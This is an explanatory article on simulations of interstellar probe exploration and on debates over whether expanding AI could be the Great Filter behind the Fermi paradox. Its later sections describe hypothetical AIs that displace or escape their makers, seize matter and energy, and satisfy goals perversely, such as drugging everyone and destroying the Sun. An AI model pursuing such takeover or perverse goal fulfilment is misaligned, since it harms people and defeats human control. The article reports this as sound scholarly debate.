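If settlements last 2 million years and launch once every million years, half the suitable systems are settled at any time. If settlements end before they can launch, the formula predicts that settlement dies out. In the simulations it sometimes survived anyway, because chance groupings of nearby systems kept resettling one another while the space around them stayed empty. In one such run, a system had about an 89% chance of going at least a million years without being settled. In another case, with 3% of systems suitable and settlements lasting a million years, the chance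 was about 10%.

Forgan, Papadogiannakis and Kitching chose a period of a million years because of how long their simulations ran. Under their formulas, extending the period makes long gaps less likely.

### Which faults affect the ratio

The density of the stars changes the absolute times but not their ratio, since it lengthens the powered and slingshot routes equally. The turning limit cuts the ratio from 113 to about 30. If the code counted changes of direction as gains in speed, the ratio for the model's slowly drifting stars could be smaller still. A faster launch also reduces the ratio, and at 900 km/s slingshots no longer save time. The motion of the stars affects both the times and the ratio, because it leaves the powered probe, the paper's baseline, unable to stop at most of its targets.

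## Self-replicating fleets and arguments about expanding AI civilisations

Nicholson and Forgan repeated the three scenarios with self-replicating probes to find out how much slingshots help a fleet. They used the same kind of box and the same 9 km/s engines. They ran each scenario ten times for each of four box sizes, the largest with 200,000 stars, for 120 runs in all.

In Forgan, Papadogiannakis and Kitching's model, each self-replicating probe gathers gas as it travels between stars and has a finished copy ready when it arrives, with no delay and no errors. A slingshot probe releases its copy just before the flyby, so both get a boost as they leave for different stars. Every probe always has an up-to-date record of which stars the others have visited or are heading for.

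A probe probably couldn't build a copy of itself from interstellar gas. At a typical galactic density of one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, each square metre of the probe's front meets about 16 milligrams of gas per light-year, nearly all of it hydrogen and helium. To collect its own mass in one light-year, a craft like Voyager would need a scoop several kilometres wide, and it would still lack enough metal. Robert Freitas's 1980 design would have mined comets and atmospheres, but a slingshot probe can't do this because it can't stop.

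### Copies matter more than slingshots

Self-replication cut the exploration time for powered flight from about 10<sup>10</sup> years to 5 to 10 million years, and for slingshot flight from 10<sup>8</sup> years to 10<sup>6</sup>. The maxspeed fleet took about as long as the powered one. Self-replication therefore makes powered exploration at least 1,000 times faster, while slingshots make exploration by a self-replicating fleet only 5 to 10 times faster. Nicholson and Forgan conclude that replication matters much more than the probes' dynamics.

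The crossing time explains most of this. A box of 200,000 stars is about 190 light-years wide, and a probe at 9 km/s needs 6.4 million years to cross it. The powered fleet already explores the box about as fast as its engines allow, so more copies would not help. The slingshot fleet crosses the box at an average of about 60 km/s, much slower than the 1,000 km/s averaged by the lone slingshot probe in the earlier simulations. This is probably because each probe in the fleet passes so few stars before the exploration is finished. A probe crossing the box in a straight line would pass about 60 stars if they were one parsec apart, whereas a lone probe can gain speed from all 200,000.

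The last 1% of stars take surprisingly long to visit, given that with hundreds of thousands of probes, one would expect some probe to be close to every remaining star. Visiting them adds about 40% to the powered fleet's time, nearly triples the slingshot fleet's time in the largest box, and accounts for half the maxspeed fleet's time.

Probes claim stars on a first-come, first-served basis, which can delay exploration. Suppose three stars remain and probes A and B are each flying to one of them. If A arrives first, it claims the third star, even if that star is far from A and right next to B's destination. B then has to stay away, so the star remains unvisited until A gets there. Engineers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which event comes first. Nicholson and Forgan suggest giving each star to the closest probe, or retiring any probe whose next trip would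 take too long. A better rule would remove most of the delay, and even a threefold delay matters little when the Galaxy is billions of years old.

It is reasonable to approximate the powered probes as sharing knowledge instantly, because a radio signal crosses the box in 190 years and a typical trip takes tens of thousands of years. The approximation is less reasonable for slingshot probes, because the fastest reach about 0.01c and could get to a neighbouring star in under 200 years, before news of another probe's claim had crossed the box.

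### From 200,000 stars to the Galaxy

Nicholson and Forgan extrapolated their results to 100 billion stars, leaving out the slow last 1%. They estimated that a powered fleet would explore the Galaxy in around 10<sup>8</sup> years and a slingshot fleet in around 10<sup>7</sup>, and concluded that both times are orders of magnitude shorter than the age of the Earth.

They did not compare these estimates with the time needed to cross the Galaxy, and the estimate for powered probes is too short. In 10<sup>8</sup> years, a probe at 9 km/s travels only 3,000 light-years. It would need 3.3 billion years to cross the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years, or half that if the fleet started at the centre. The extrapolation treats the Galaxy as a larger version of the box. At one star per cubic parsec, 100 billion stars would fit into a cube 15,000 light-years wide, which a probe would still take 500 million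 years to cross. The Galaxy's stars are spread across a much wider disc.

The slingshot estimate requires an average speed of 0.01c, which is about the highest speed the simulated probes reached. At the 60 km/s the fleet averaged in the simulation box, crossing the disc would take about 500 million years. Probes would keep gaining speed over a longer journey, so the actual time probably lies between 10 million and 500 million years.

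A powered fleet would therefore need up to three quarters of the Earth's age to explore the Galaxy. It could still have reached us if it had set out early enough, and so could settlers carried by the motion of the stars.

### Why expanding AI is a poor Great Filter

Other writers have used similar reasoning to ask whether AI could explain the Fermi paradox, though Nicholson and Forgan do not discuss AI. The economist Robin Hanson coined the term Great Filter for whatever makes it very unlikely that lifeless matter leads to a visibly expanding civilisation. The filter may lie behind us, for example if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if civilisations like ours nearly always destroy themselves. People who worry that AI will displace humanity might suppose that AI has already displaced every other civilisation.

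Katja Grace argued against this in a 2010 blog post, *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 forum post about unfriendly AI (UFAI), explains the argument for beginners. It starts from Hanson's remark that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Unlike an asteroid that destroys a civilisation, an AI that displaces its makers could go on to travel between the stars itself, and almost any goal would give it a reason to gather more matter and energy. If this had happened often, we should see such AIs at work, or they should already have taken the Earth apart.

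The argument requires only one AI to expand, since one would be enough to fill the Galaxy. If a million civilisations in the Galaxy had reached our stage and lost control to AI, and only one in a thousand of those AIs had spread, there would still be a thousand expanding AIs.

This argument is about what explains the silence. It does not show that AI is safe, because if life is extremely rare, the sky would be empty even if AI displaced every civilisation that built it. The post concludes that the more confident we are that the filter lies ahead, the less we should expect AI to be the main danger. Anyone confident that AI is the main danger should conclude that most of the filter is behind us.

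In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a summary of her thesis, Grace gives a reason to expect a large filter ahead. Under the self-indication assumption, one of the principles she uses, a possible world is more probable the more people it contains whom you could be. This favours worlds where many civilisations reach our stage. Since few or none of them go on to expand visibly, something must usually stop them later. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to worry more about disasters that leave nothing behind to expand visibly, and relatively less about AI, but philosophers dispute the self-indication assumption.

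### AI that never leaves home

The argument fails if AI destroys civilisations and does not expand into space itself. Garrett (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that AI ends civilisations before they have stable settlements on more than one planet. A typical technological civilisation would then last less than 200 years. He finds this consistent with the failure to detect any, even under optimistic assumptions about how often they arise.

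A short lifetime would explain the lack of radio signals better than the lack of probes, because a civilisation needs to launch only one self-replicating probe before it ends. Garrett's explanation also depends on whether the AI survives. If the AI starts a war that destroys both the machines and their makers, nothing is left to expand, but a surviving AI has the rest of its star's life to build a spacecraft.

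An AI might survive and still stay at home because its goals are limited. One commenter on the 2012 post imagined an AI told to keep everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It could meet that goal by drugging everyone, destroying the Sun and shutting itself down. Another replied that an AI trying to be as sure as possible of success would send out probes anyway, to gather resources and guard against anything going wrong. Some AIs may well have goals they can achieve locally, but, as with Hart's stay-at-home civilisations, this would explain the absence of alien probes only if it were true of nearly all of them.

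### Machines that spread quietly

Hanson assumes that an expanding AI would be easy to see, but Ivliev (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that it might not be. A 10 kg probe travelling at 0.01c has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. If each probe then built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion within a few million years, with no need to enclose stars or dismantle planets.

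In 2026 the astronomer Sergey Popov suggested that rational AI advisers would talk civilisations out of expanding, since the usual motives are prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that a backup of a civilisation's knowledge that takes few resources is a rational precaution, and that only one civilisation would need to think so for expansion to happen.

Quiet machines would explain why a survey for galaxies glowing with the waste heat of huge engineering projects found no obvious cases, but not why no machines have been found here. Ivliev accepts that an old civilisation within reach should have left something in or near the Solar System, and concludes that there was probably no such civilisation. But small artefacts are easy to miss, so their apparent absence is much weaker evidence than the absence of an AI that uses up whole planets.

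Machines might also hide from older rivals. A commenter on the 2012 post described a game with 100 players, none of whom knows which is the strongest. Each chooses to expand or hide. If the strongest player expands, it wins a large prize and the others get nothing. If it hides, everyone who hid gets a small prize and everyone who expanded gets nothing. When all the others hide, a player who expands has a 1 in 100 chance of the large prize, so expanding gives a better average result only if that prize is more than 100 times the small one. A civilisation that values every star equally would value a galaxy of 100 billion stars at far more than 100 times one star system, so hiding would make sense for it only if it were very averse to risk.

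### Mutants and predators

Sagan and Newman argued in 1983 that sensible civilisations would never build self-replicating probes, because copying errors could produce probes with different goals, which might multiply like a cancer and destroy the life they were sent to find. Tipler had already argued that designers can protect their machines against such errors, as engineers do with computer data, and could do it better than evolution has. Keith Wiley argued in 2011 that probes would copy themselves far fewer times than the cells of a human body divide. Nicholson and Forgan think this comparison understates the risk, because each probe contains many parts that could go wrong, but they agree that the danger would not deter every civilisation.

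Copying errors build up along each line of descent, so the number of generations matters more than the total number of probes. A line that crosses the Galaxy in hops of 100 light-years needs about 1,000 generations. Controlling errors over that many generations is a serious engineering problem, but a mutation that made probes multiply without restraint would also make them easier to detect. The danger of mutation explains why we have seen no probes only if all potential builders foresee it and refrain, and an AI that had already escaped its makers' control might not share their caution.

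Others have suggested that mutant probes would hunt the rest. Wiley replied that the explorers are always moving outwards at top speed, so predators with the same engines could hardly catch them. Probes that stay behind to watch a planet would be easier prey, so predators might destroy the ones watching some civilisations. Kipping reports that Forgan studied predators in 2019 and found that they generally do not reduce the probe population by much.

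### Observers in the gaps

An AI that expands at nearly the speed of light would give almost no warning. If it starts *d* light-years away and travels at a fraction *u* of the speed of light, its probes arrive

*d* / *u* − *d*

years after the first light from its launch. From 100,000 light-years away, the warning time is 900,000 years at 0.1c but only 100 years at 0.999c. One commenter on the 2012 post concluded that fast-expanding AIs could be common without our seeing any, because observers like us can exist only in places that no AI has reached. Another replied that if such AIs were common, they would have filled most of the available space long ago, and most civilisations that saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier than we do.

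Kipping calculates how common such expansion would have to be to fill the Universe. Galaxies launch waves of expansion at random at a constant average rate, starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Each wave spreads as a sphere and leaves no observers like us behind it. The waves could consist of AIs, simpler self-replicating probes or anything else that spreads. If *X* is the average number of waves that would have reached a galaxy by now, counting any that started there, the fraction of galaxies filled is

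*f* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>.

Expansion waves travelling at 0.1c would fill half the Universe by today if about one galaxy in a million had launched one. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. The unfilled fraction falls exponentially as the launch rate rises, so ten times as many launches would fill 99.9% of the Universe.

Even in a Universe that is 99.9% full, observers would arise in the gaps and find nobody nearby. Kipping therefore accepts that we can infer little about how full the Universe is from our existence in an empty region, unless we also assume something about which universes are likely to contain us.

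The self-indication assumption is one candidate. Kipping supposes that civilisations like ours arise in proportion to the launch rate λ. The number that exist today is then proportional to λ*e*<sup>−*k*λ</sup>, where *k* depends on the speed of the waves and how long they have had to spread. This number peaks at *k*λ = 1, when the Universe is 63% full, because fewer civilisations arise at lower launch rates and waves fill more of the places where they could arise at higher ones. On this reasoning, expansion is common and we are in one of the remaining gaps. Hart and Tipler concluded the opposite from the same lack of evidence for aliens. Kipping calls the calculation heuristic, and it depends on the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that Grace also used.

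### How little slingshots change

Recent work on expansion between galaxies does not use slingshots. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg considered probes launched at 50%, 80% and 99% of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, a flyby of a star like the Sun would add at most about half a metre per second. Kipping treats each galaxy as full as soon as one of its civilisations launches a wave, because filling it takes so little time compared with the age of the Universe.

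Kipping's result depends strongly on probe speed, because *X* grows with the cube of the speed. Slingshots around ordinary stars gave the simulated probes a top speed of roughly 0.01c. At that speed, waves would have to start in about one galaxy in a thousand to fill half the Universe.

Within the Galaxy, slingshots make little difference to the share of fleets that would have reached us by now. Suppose civilisations launched fleets at a steady rate over the past 10 billion years. If each fleet takes 100 million years to reach us, 99% of the fleets would have arrived. If slingshots cut that to 10 million years, the figure would be 99.9%. Even if every fleet took 3.3 billion years, the time a powered one needs to cross the whole disc, two thirds would have arrived.

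The case against AI as the Great Filter therefore depends much more on how many civilisations reach our stage, whether the AIs that displace them survive and expand, and whether anyone would be around to notice than on how fast the fleets travel. If one AI in a thousand expands instead of one in a hundred, we should expect a tenth as many fleets to have arrived by now. Making every fleet ten times faster would raise the expected number by less than 1%.
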